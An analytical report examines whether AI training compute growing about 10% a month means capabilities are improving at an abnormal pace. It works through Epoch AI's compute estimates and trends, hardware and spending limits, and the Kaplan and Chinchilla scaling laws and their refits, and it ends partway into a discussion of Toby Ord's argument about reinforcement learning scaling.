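# AI training compute growing about 10% a month: does it imply an unusually fast pace of capability improvement?

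## What does the claim say, and what would count as a non-normal pace?

Developers train today's leading AI models with programs that repeatedly show a model examples, measure its errors and adjust its internal numbers to reduce those errors. The amount of arithmetic used to train leading models has grown several-fold every year for more than a decade. Some writers conclude from this growth that AI as a whole is improving faster than ordinary technologies do.

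Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, gives a popular version of the claim in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026). Since he began working on AI in 2010, the computation used to train a leading model has grown a trillionfold, from roughly 10¹⁴ operations to more than 10²⁶. He argues that people evolved to expect linear change, so their intuition misleads them about this growth. OpenAI made the underlying case more cautiously in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018). It said that algorithms, data and computing power drive AI progress, and that computing power is the easiest of these to measure. In many domains, more computing power seemed to improve performance predictably, though a huge computation sometimes only exposed the weakness of the algorithm.

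### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, grows by about 10% a month for leading models.
2. More training compute makes models more capable.
3. More data, repeated passes over the same data and more experiments with algorithms add to the effect.
4. The growth will last for years.
5. Therefore AI capabilities will improve at a pace that ordinary technologies do not show.

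These steps have different kinds of support. Past growth in training compute is documented, though the figures are estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026) that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, which is somewhat faster than 10% a month. The link from compute to capability is a statistical regularity. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that these formulas may break down at untested scales. The claim that growth will continue is a forecast, and it depends on money and electricity as much as on computer science.

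The steps are also not independent. Researchers test new algorithms on the same kind of chips that train the models, so a chip shortage would hurt both. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that experiments might then become harder to run, training runs would eventually grow more slowly, and AI progress would probably slow as well. Anyone who doubts that compute growth will last therefore also has a reason to expect less algorithmic progress.

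Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow without an estimate of how much capability improves with a given increase in compute, and a standard for judging whether that pace is fast. "More compute makes models more capable" gives a direction but no rate, and it would be true even if each tenfold increase in compute improved a model only slightly. The premises also include no other technology, or earlier period of AI's own history, to compare the pace with.

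### Compute, and what it pays for

"Compute" is short for computing resources, and people use it loosely to mean chips, their speed, or the amount of calculation they carry out. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 10¹¹ seconds, more than 3,000 years, to carry out 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in parallel for weeks or months. Training compute can therefore grow because developers use more chips, train for longer, or use better chips. Loose use of the term can mislead readers. Suleyman, for example, describes the trillionfold rise as growth in training data but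 gives the figures in operations.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and usually uses the most compute. The model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. One complete use of that data is called a pass, and developers who run short of new data can make several passes. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Mathematics and programming suit this stage because a program can often check the answer. Both stages count towards training compute.

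Training compute does not include inference compute, which a finished model uses each time somebody runs it. Using more inference compute has become a second way to improve performance. Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from this extra computation at the time of use, and from training after the pretraining stage, rather than from larger models alone. Capability can therefore rise faster than training compute would suggest, but part of the improvement then comes from other sources. Companies also run research experiments, which make up most of their compute spending according to the same report, and the training total for a released model does not include the compute used for these experiments.

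One more quantity needs care. Better methods and better data let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers call this fall in the required compute algorithmic progress, and they fold it into a single number:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a reference date

If a company trains this year's model with four times as much compute as last year's, using methods that need only a third as many operations for the same result, its effective compute has risen twelvefold. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives these yearly rates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, splits the growth in compute into the yearly gain in compute per dollar (1.5 times) and the growth of investment in hardware (2.5 times). Multiplying these by the gain from algorithms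 (3 times) gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10 because each factor is uncertain. Training compute that grows 10% a month, with the same threefold gain from algorithms, would multiply effective compute by about 9.4 a year.

Effective compute already includes the gains from algorithmic experiments, so someone who starts from it can easily count those gains twice by adding them as a further boost.

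### What 10% a month amounts to

Monthly growth compounds, so twelve months at 10% multiply compute by 1.1¹², or 3.14. Adding 10% of the starting amount each month would multiply it by only 2.2. In general, a monthly rate *r* gives a yearly factor of (1 + *r*)¹² and a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) months.

| Growth per month | Factor per year | Doubling time | What grows at about this rate |
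|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 1.41 | 24 months | Computing power on chips under Moore's law |
| 3.4% | 1.49 | 21 months | AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 |
| 7.9% | 2.5 | 9.1 months | Combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter |
| 10% | 3.14 | 7.3 months | Training compute, as the argument has it |
| 12.2% | 4 | 6 months | Training compute, lower estimate |
| 14.4% | 5 | 5.2 months | Training compute, higher estimate |

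The figures for chips sold and performance per dollar come from Epoch AI. The two estimates for training compute are the low and high ends of the range, four to five times a year, that Epoch AI has recommended as a summary of the recent trend.

Small differences in the first column become large within a few years. Over five years, compute grows about 300-fold at 10% a month and about 3,100-fold at five times a year. Training compute rose from 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a factor of nearly 70. An increase of that size takes about 44 months at 10% a month and about 31 months at five times a year.

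### What an exponential input leaves open

If training compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches C(t) = C₀gᵗ after *t* years. The resulting growth in capability, K, depends on how much capability a given increase in compute produces.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, *b*, to a capability score, so that K = a + b log₁₀C. Substituting the formula for compute gives K(t) = K(0) + (b log₁₀g)t, a straight line. At 10% a month, log₁₀g is about 0.5, so the score rises at a steady rate of *b* points every two years. If capability were instead proportional to compute, it would triple every year, as compute does. Power laws, K = kC^α with α between 0 and 1, fall between these two cases, where capability grows exponentially but only by a factor of g^α a year. Forethought's essay derives an exponent of one twentieth from OpenAI's 2020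 scaling laws, using the reciprocal of prediction error as its measure of accuracy. With that exponent, a 3.14-fold increase in compute over a year improves accuracy by about 6%. Genewein and colleagues accept that exponential growth in effective compute may produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, "or anything in-between".

The apparent pace also depends on how capability is measured, because capability has no natural unit. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best models' score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete with 80% success had doubled about every seven months for six years. The first trend is linear and the second is exponential, even though their later years cover much the same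 generation of models. Neither scale is wrong, but a ten-point gain on an index may be a small or large improvement in capability, and we can't tell which from the index alone.

"Pace" could mean either of two things that Ord distinguishes: progress per year, which has been impressive, or progress per unit of compute, which has been poor. The argument is about progress per year, so poor returns on compute do not refute it as long as compute keeps multiplying. But they make the argument depend heavily on whether that growth can continue.

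### Three meanings of "not normal"

People who call AI's pace abnormal may mean that AI capabilities improve faster than technologies such as aircraft, chips or medicines did. Testing that claim requires a measure of what AI can do and a matching measure for the other technology. Other technologies have improved at very different rates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose scenarios Bengio and colleagues reproduce, picked several historical analogues for AI's possible futures. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. But computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020, so exponential improvement alone would not set AI apart from either.

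Growth in training compute cannot stand in for the missing measure of AI, because compute is an input to AI development, while Moore's law describes an output of chipmaking. *On AI and Compute*, an essay about an older estimate that compute doubled every 3.5 months, shows how differently people can interpret the same number. A trend five times faster than Moore's law first looked like a sign of huge advances to come. The researcher Ryan Carey attributed it mainly to increased spending, since the compute that a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, and he thought even the largest firms could not sustain that increase. There is a similar gap today, with chip performance per dollar growing 3.4% a month, close to Moore's law, and training compute growing 14.4% a month on the higher estimate.

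"Not normal" can also mean faster than AI's own past. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Steady growth in compute is weak evidence for such a speed-up, because compute was already growing steadily. If it keeps multiplying by the same factor each year, and each increase improves capability as much as before, the past trend should continue. Acceleration would need another cause, such as compute growing at a rising rate, compute improving capability more than it used to, or AI systems taking over a growing part of AI research.

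Finally, the claim may be that AI changes work and the economy faster than earlier technologies did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. Their view does not require capabilities to stall, and in a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they tell readers not to adopt the view merely because a new model disappoints.

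Compute growth is only indirectly connected to such effects, which can be smaller or larger than the technical gains suggest. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, its technical improvement was consistent with scaling laws; a predictable technical gain may not be worth its price to customers. Forethought's essay suggests that financial returns could also climb steeply with modest gains in quality. For example, a slight improvement that makes a system reliable enough to do a job unsupervised may raise its value to an employer from very little to the equivalent of a salary.

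## Is training compute really growing about 10% a month?

Up to mid-2025, training compute for the largest models grew somewhat faster than 10% a month. Growth since then is much less certain because leading laboratories publish few of the details needed to calculate it. Nearly all the figures in this debate come from Epoch AI, so they depend heavily on how its researchers estimate the compute used in training runs that developers have barely described.

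### How researchers estimate a training run

A few developers report their models' training compute outright. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's database of AI models, describes two main methods. One works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. In large runs it is usually 30–50%, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For example, OpenAI reported training ImageGPT, an image model, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Each V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at 30% utilisation the run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

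The other method counts operations from the model's design and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more. At that rate, the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP that Epoch AI lists for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, correspond to about 300 billion tokens. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the information, because it doesn't have to guess utilisation.

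For many closed models, Epoch AI lacks the information for either method and has to estimate compute from test scores. It uses models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to score on each of many tests, then uses those curves to estimate how much compute would produce the closed model's scores. These estimates assume that more compute improves scores, so they can't be used as evidence that it does, and Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude them from any analysis of that relationship.

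The guide grades estimates by confidence. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. GPT-4's figure is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4's successor, GPT-4.5, on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. The high ends of those ranges give 4.6 times as many chip-days as the low ends, and uncertainty about how fully the chips were used widens the range of possible compute further.

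Companies' occasional remarks narrow the range only a little. Willison (2025) reproduces a message in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This does little more than set an upper limit on the model's training compute.

### From single runs to a trend

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date. The slope gives the yearly growth factor. Errors in single estimates affect the slope less over longer periods. A threefold error in the estimate at one end of a five-year span changes the yearly factor by about 25%, while the same error over a single year changes it threefold.

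A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the months after February 2022, the estimate was 4.4, but the interval was much wider, from 1.5 to 11.8. Growth of 10% a month is a factor of 3.14 a year, which is below the interval for the full period but well within the one for the later months.

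The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included. "Notable" models include highly cited, record-setting, historically important and widely used ones, and many of them are small. A later Epoch AI fit to 428 such models has a headline growth rate of 4.4 times a year since 2010, although the accompanying regression gives 4.7. Training compute for models that ranked among the ten largest at release grew faster than this in the early years, then slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018.

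That last figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind that used enormous amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3 times a year, just over 10% a month. Epoch AI excluded them because, unlike other models, they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. The exclusion seems less clearly justified today, because language model developers also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts.

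Language models started with less training compute than the rest of the field, and their compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from 2017 to 2024 as they caught up. For the ten largest language models after mid-2020, the estimate is a factor of 5 a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI's current dashboard, which follows the top five, also shows fivefold annual growth. Growth of 10% a month is about a factor of 3.1 a year, at the very bottom of the interval for the largest language models.

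### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips in a training run, the length of the run and the speed of the chips. It used models from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest when released.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
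| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the three factors multiply. Together, the factors imply growth of about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI found for total compute in the same models, because different models are missing data on different factors. For models with data on all three, the combined growth was 4.3x a year. Utilisation may have contributed a further 1.1x a year, but the researchers left it out because only 22 models had data on it.

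A third of the growth in training compute came from longer runs, and developers can't keep extending those. If runs kept getting 50% longer every year, their methods would soon be out of date before they finished. Had runs stayed the same length, compute would have grown only by a factor of 2.4 a year, or about 7.5% a month, through more and faster chips.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) makes a similar correction but arrives at a higher number. It predicts that training runs will stop getting longer, and perhaps get shorter, because algorithms are improving quickly and a model can't use improvements discovered halfway through a long run. It multiplies growth in spending (2.6 times a year) by growth in operations per dollar (1.35 times a year) to get 3.5 times a year, or 11% a month. It describes this as a best guess and says growth could be much slower.

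### Other growth rates, and what they measure

Several other figures cited for the growth of "AI compute" differ by more than a factor of two a year, mostly because they measure different things.

| What is growing | Period or date | Factor per year | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | since 2020 | 5 | 14.4% |
| Training compute of notable models | since 2010 | 4.4 | 13.1% |
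| OpenAI's total computing power | 2024 and 2025 | 4.1 | 12.5% |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | November 2026 | 4 | 12.2% |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3 | 10.5% |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | November 2026 | 3 | 9.6% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | since mid-2024 | 2.3 | 7.2% |

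Only the top two rows measure training compute. The others measure resources that developers could use for training, and also use for much else.

The chip-sales figure covers every buyer in the world. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

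The record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months, or about 10% growth a month. However, Epoch AI based this trend on just ten record-setting observations, and when its researchers randomly varied the data to imitate measurement error, the yearly growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. The largest data centre may also differ in size from the largest training cluster, because its owner may divide it among several jobs or customers, and a developer could link several sites for one run, though this is still uncommon. The record for electrical capacity has doubled more slowly, every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

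Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's index of its research. Spending is a poor stand-in for training compute because it also covers running finished models for customers. The amount of compute a dollar buys also varies. Better chips normally let a company's computing power grow faster than its spending, but the rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026.

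### How training can outgrow the supply of chips

The largest training runs can grow by a factor of 5 a year for a while even if the world's chip sales grow by a factor of only 2.5, because those runs use only a small part of the world's chips. Longer runs explain some of the gap. Leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total is probably still under half if the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. The rest goes to smaller developers and to uses such as social media recommendation systems. OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the industry's. The company tripled the electrical capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing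 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into a 17-fold rise in computing power over the two years. The world's installed AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

A simple calculation in the first of these articles shows how long such a difference could last. If two companies held 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their own each year while the world total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and passing 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry produced chips, and this limit largely determines how long compute growth can last.

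A developer can also give a larger share of its own chips to a single run, and there is plenty of room for this. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that the largest site could complete more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Twenty runs at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4.5's training.

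### What the count omits or blurs

Reinforcement learning is the largest difficulty. Epoch AI's total for a model includes pretraining, but its database records fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in a separate column. When developers train an existing model heavily with reinforcement learning, the published total may therefore rise by much less than the compute they used.

Until recently, post-training (the stages after pretraining) hardly affected total training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get more benefit from scaling up post-training. When post-training accounts for 1% of a run, tripling it raises total compute by only 2%, yet Epoch AI estimates that this helped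 at least as much as tripling pretraining. Laboratories therefore focused on post-training, and total training compute grew more slowly for many of the best models. Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary, because once post-training makes up a large part of the run, tripling it takes nearly as much compute as tripling everything.

It is also unclear what counts as part of one model's training. Developers sometimes use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. The smaller model's total could reasonably include or exclude the large model's compute, and the two totals might differ by a factor of ten or more.

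The count leaves out compute used for experiments, which can grow even while final runs shrink. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than final runs. Projections put the figure for 2025 at about $9 billion, or 1.8 times as much. If each dollar bought 49% more computing power, as Epoch AI's recent trend for chips suggests, the compute it bought grew by a factor of about 2.7, or 8.6% a month. OpenAI also released GPT-5 in 2025, and its final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, so someone looking only at final runs would wrongly conclude that OpenAI was cutting back on compute for developing models.

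Finally, growth in recorded compute can partly reflect a change in precision, the number of binary digits used to store each number. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore double the recorded compute without buying a chip or lengthening the run, although the less precise operations may be less useful. The switch happens only once, so spread over five years it would inflate the yearly growth factor by about 15%. Precision also affects comparisons between sources, because Epoch AI rates data centres by their 8-bit speed, while Lee's comparison with GPT-4 uses 16-bit speed.

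### How well 10% a month fits 2025 and 2026

The last very large run with a usable public estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 (3.5 × 10²⁶) and GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10²⁶), both from February 2025. The Grok 4 estimate is rough because Epoch AI says it relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, which is growth of 4.2 times a year, or 12.8% a month. At 10% a month, the largest run of July 2025 would have used only about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The slower rate could be right only if Epoch AI overestimated Grok 4's compute by a factor of more than four. That is possible, but two earlier models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, also used more compute than growth of 10% a month would have produced.

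Growth is slower if "leading models" means the most capable ones rather than the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most models with state-of-the-art performance used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which works out to growth of under 4% a month. If OpenAI had kept multiplying compute about a hundredfold with each generation, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. OpenAI instead got a better model from a smaller run. So for 2025, 10% a month is too low for the biggest training runs and much too high for the models that performed best.

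No comparable public estimate exists for 2026. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows training compute growing fivefold a year, but it also reports a rise of about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at that rate. This suggests that the trend is based mainly on models released by 2025. Epoch said in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed models from after early 2025.

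The available hardware limits how large a training run could have been. If the compute used in the largest run had grown 10% a month after Grok 4, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. At five times a year, it would have reached 4.9 × 10²⁷. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. A run of that length would need a little over half the site at the slower growth rate and slightly more than all of it at the faster rate. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, so a run using the whole site seems unlikely, but one at the slower rate is demanding but plausible.

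If developers gave about the same share of their capacity to their largest training run in 2026 as they had before, the compute used in that run should have grown about as fast as capacity. Trends in chip sales, data centres and spending suggest that capacity grew roughly 8% to 12% a month. Growth of 10% a month is therefore a sensible middle estimate for 2026, but it is inferred from these trends, and a single disclosed training run could show it to be wrong.

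## How much capability does extra compute buy?

A language model's basic score in pretraining is its prediction error. The model reads text it wasn't trained on and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. This error falls so regularly as models grow that developers use small runs to plan large ones. But success at the tasks customers care about follows prediction error much less closely.

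### The formula

The most widely used scaling law splits prediction error, L, into three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too small a model, and the third is that from having too little data. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs of different sizes.

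Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget C has to trade size against data. The best balance comes where a 1% larger model would lower the second term by as much as 1% less data would raise the third, which means αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If a developer keeps to this balance as the budget grows, N rises in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and both terms shrink at the same rate:

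L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β)

L − E is the reducible error, the part that more compute can remove. The exponent γ measures how much extra compute improves models, at least at prediction.

### The 2020 and 2022 estimates

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that error fell as a power of model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Its formula for compute included no irreducible error, so total error fell as C^(−0.057), where C is compute. The paper also advised developers to spend most new compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice, and GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large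 Language Models* (2026).

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, although many developers now use a much higher ratio to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

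Much of the disagreement came from how the 2020 team counted parameters. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point out that the team left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. When they simulated the 2022 study with the 2020 team's counting method and small model sizes, they got nearly the same advice as the 2020 team. These two differences, together with the missing irreducible part, explain most of the gap in the compute exponent.

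The 2022 fit had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which the 2022 team confirmed, and the published paper had also rounded the results too coarsely. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, contradicting the 20 that the same team had used for Chinchilla. The corrected fit agrees with Chinchilla:

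L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

These exponents give a γ of 0.178, compared with 0.155 for the original 2022 fit. Because α and β are nearly equal, γ barely changes if a developer uses a different fixed ratio of data to model size, as long as the data doesn't run out.

### Four years at 10% a month

Growth of 10% a month for four years multiplies compute by 1.1⁴⁸, or about 97. Under the corrected fit, this cuts the reducible error to 97^(−0.178), or 44%, of its starting value.

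| Increase in compute | Time needed at 10% a month | Reducible error left, corrected fit | Reducible error left, original 2022 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7 months | 88% | 90% |
| 10× | 2 years | 66% | 70% |
| 97× | 4 years | 44% | 49% |
| 1,000× | 6 years | 29% | 34% |

The reducible error halves about every 41 months if compute grows 10% a month, or every 29 months if it grows fivefold a year.

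Total error falls much less. Suppose the four years start from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, split optimally between model size and data. The corrected formula then gives a reducible error of about 0.084 on top of the irreducible 1.817. After four years, the reducible error is 0.037, and total error has fallen 2.5%, from 1.901 to 1.854. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.9% to 15.7%.

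These figures are long extrapolations. A run combining the largest model and the most data in the 2022 study would have used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and GPT-4 used about 400 times as much. The standard error of the irreducible part is 0.03, more than a third of the reducible error at GPT-4's scale, so nobody can say with confidence how much error was left to remove.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, refitted four published sets of training runs by the standard method and then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set, these alternative fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Compute growing 10% a month takes 28 to 52 months to increase by those factors. Some of the spread arose because the standard method had not found the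 best fit, but on artificial data even two fits within 1% of the optimum differed by a factor of 75.

The shape of the formula may also be slightly wrong. It treats size and data as independent, but *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing both together lowers error more than the sum of the two terms allows. For runs larger than any in the fitted data, the formula missed the true error by 2.5% on average in one dataset and 5.2% in another. A miss that large is as big as the entire four-year improvement in the example, although it would distort the calculated improvement less if it affected the start and the end equally. The formula's practical advice on balancing size and data has held up better than its exact numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and still reached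 much the same balance.

### From prediction error to finished tasks

A 2.5% fall in total error could matter, because small differences in error can accompany large differences in test scores. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with the same compute, and putting their sizes and data into the corrected formula gives Chinchilla a total error only about 1% lower. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, which was more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher's score.

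Test scores can jump even when a model improves steadily, partly because tests usually mark each answer right or wrong. A model that gets slightly better at every part of a problem may go from nearly always failing it to nearly always solving it. If a test contains many problems of similar difficulty, the model starts solving them all at about the same time, and its score rises suddenly.

Long tasks also magnify small gains. If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each fails independently with probability *f*, the chance of finishing is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a 2% failure rate, a model completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. Halving the failure rate to 1% raises that to 37%, and doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time, from 34 steps to 69. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* explains Ord's argument that AI agents fail at a roughly constant rate per unit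 of task length. If he is right, this model is a fair approximation.

Extra compute can't account for the observed gains by itself. If failures per step fell in proportion to reducible error, four years of 10% monthly growth, or 97 times the compute, would let models finish tasks 2.3 times as long. Even fivefold yearly growth over the same period would give only 3.2 times. The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every seven months, which is more than a hundredfold increase in four years. Either failure rates on these tasks fall much faster than reducible error does, or most of the gain has come from better methods, reinforcement learning and models that correct their own mistakes.

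Lower prediction error may also not improve a model's performance on a given task at all. The error is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could lower it by learning more names, spellings and stock phrases without getting better at accounting or programming. A model could also get better at every step of a task except one that it always fails, and so still fail the task. If a model already scores 98% on a test, its score can rise by at most two percentage points.

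How large a gain looks depends on the scale. Raising a success rate from 98% to 99% can be described as a gain of one percentage point, a halving of failures, or a doubling of feasible task length. Test scores plotted against the logarithm of compute often follow an S-curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again near 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows such curves for several families of models on mathematics and programming tests. The middle of the S looks like a straight line, and researchers usually publish that part because most of the improvement happens there.

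### What compute adds to task length

An informal estimate from 2025 relates training compute to task length directly, rather than through prediction error. It combined published task lengths, measured by how long a human expert would need, with Epoch AI's compute figures for the same models. Models with ten times the training compute handled tasks about five times as long. For OpenAI's GPT models alone, the factor was 3.2, but that fit used only four data points.

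Over four years of 10% monthly compute growth, those two slopes imply that task length grows 24-fold and 10-fold. The larger slope implies that task length doubles about every ten months, slower than the observed seven months. If compute instead grows fivefold a year, the same slope implies a doubling every seven and a half months, close to the observed rate.

Newer models had both more compute and better methods, and the estimate cannot separate their effects, so this match doesn't show that compute caused the gains. Methods can matter a lot. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but could handle much longer tasks. The fivefold figure is best read as the combined effect of a tenfold rise in compute and the better methods of the same period. Compute alone probably had a smaller effect. The estimate's author later stopped relying on it because task lengths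 began rising faster once reasoning models arrived, and there were no reliable compute figures for the leading ones.

### Ord's case that the newer kinds of scaling are weaker

The discussion so far covers only pretraining. Extra compute may improve capability at a different rate in reinforcement learning or in longer reasoning at the time of use. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that extra compute improves capability far less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

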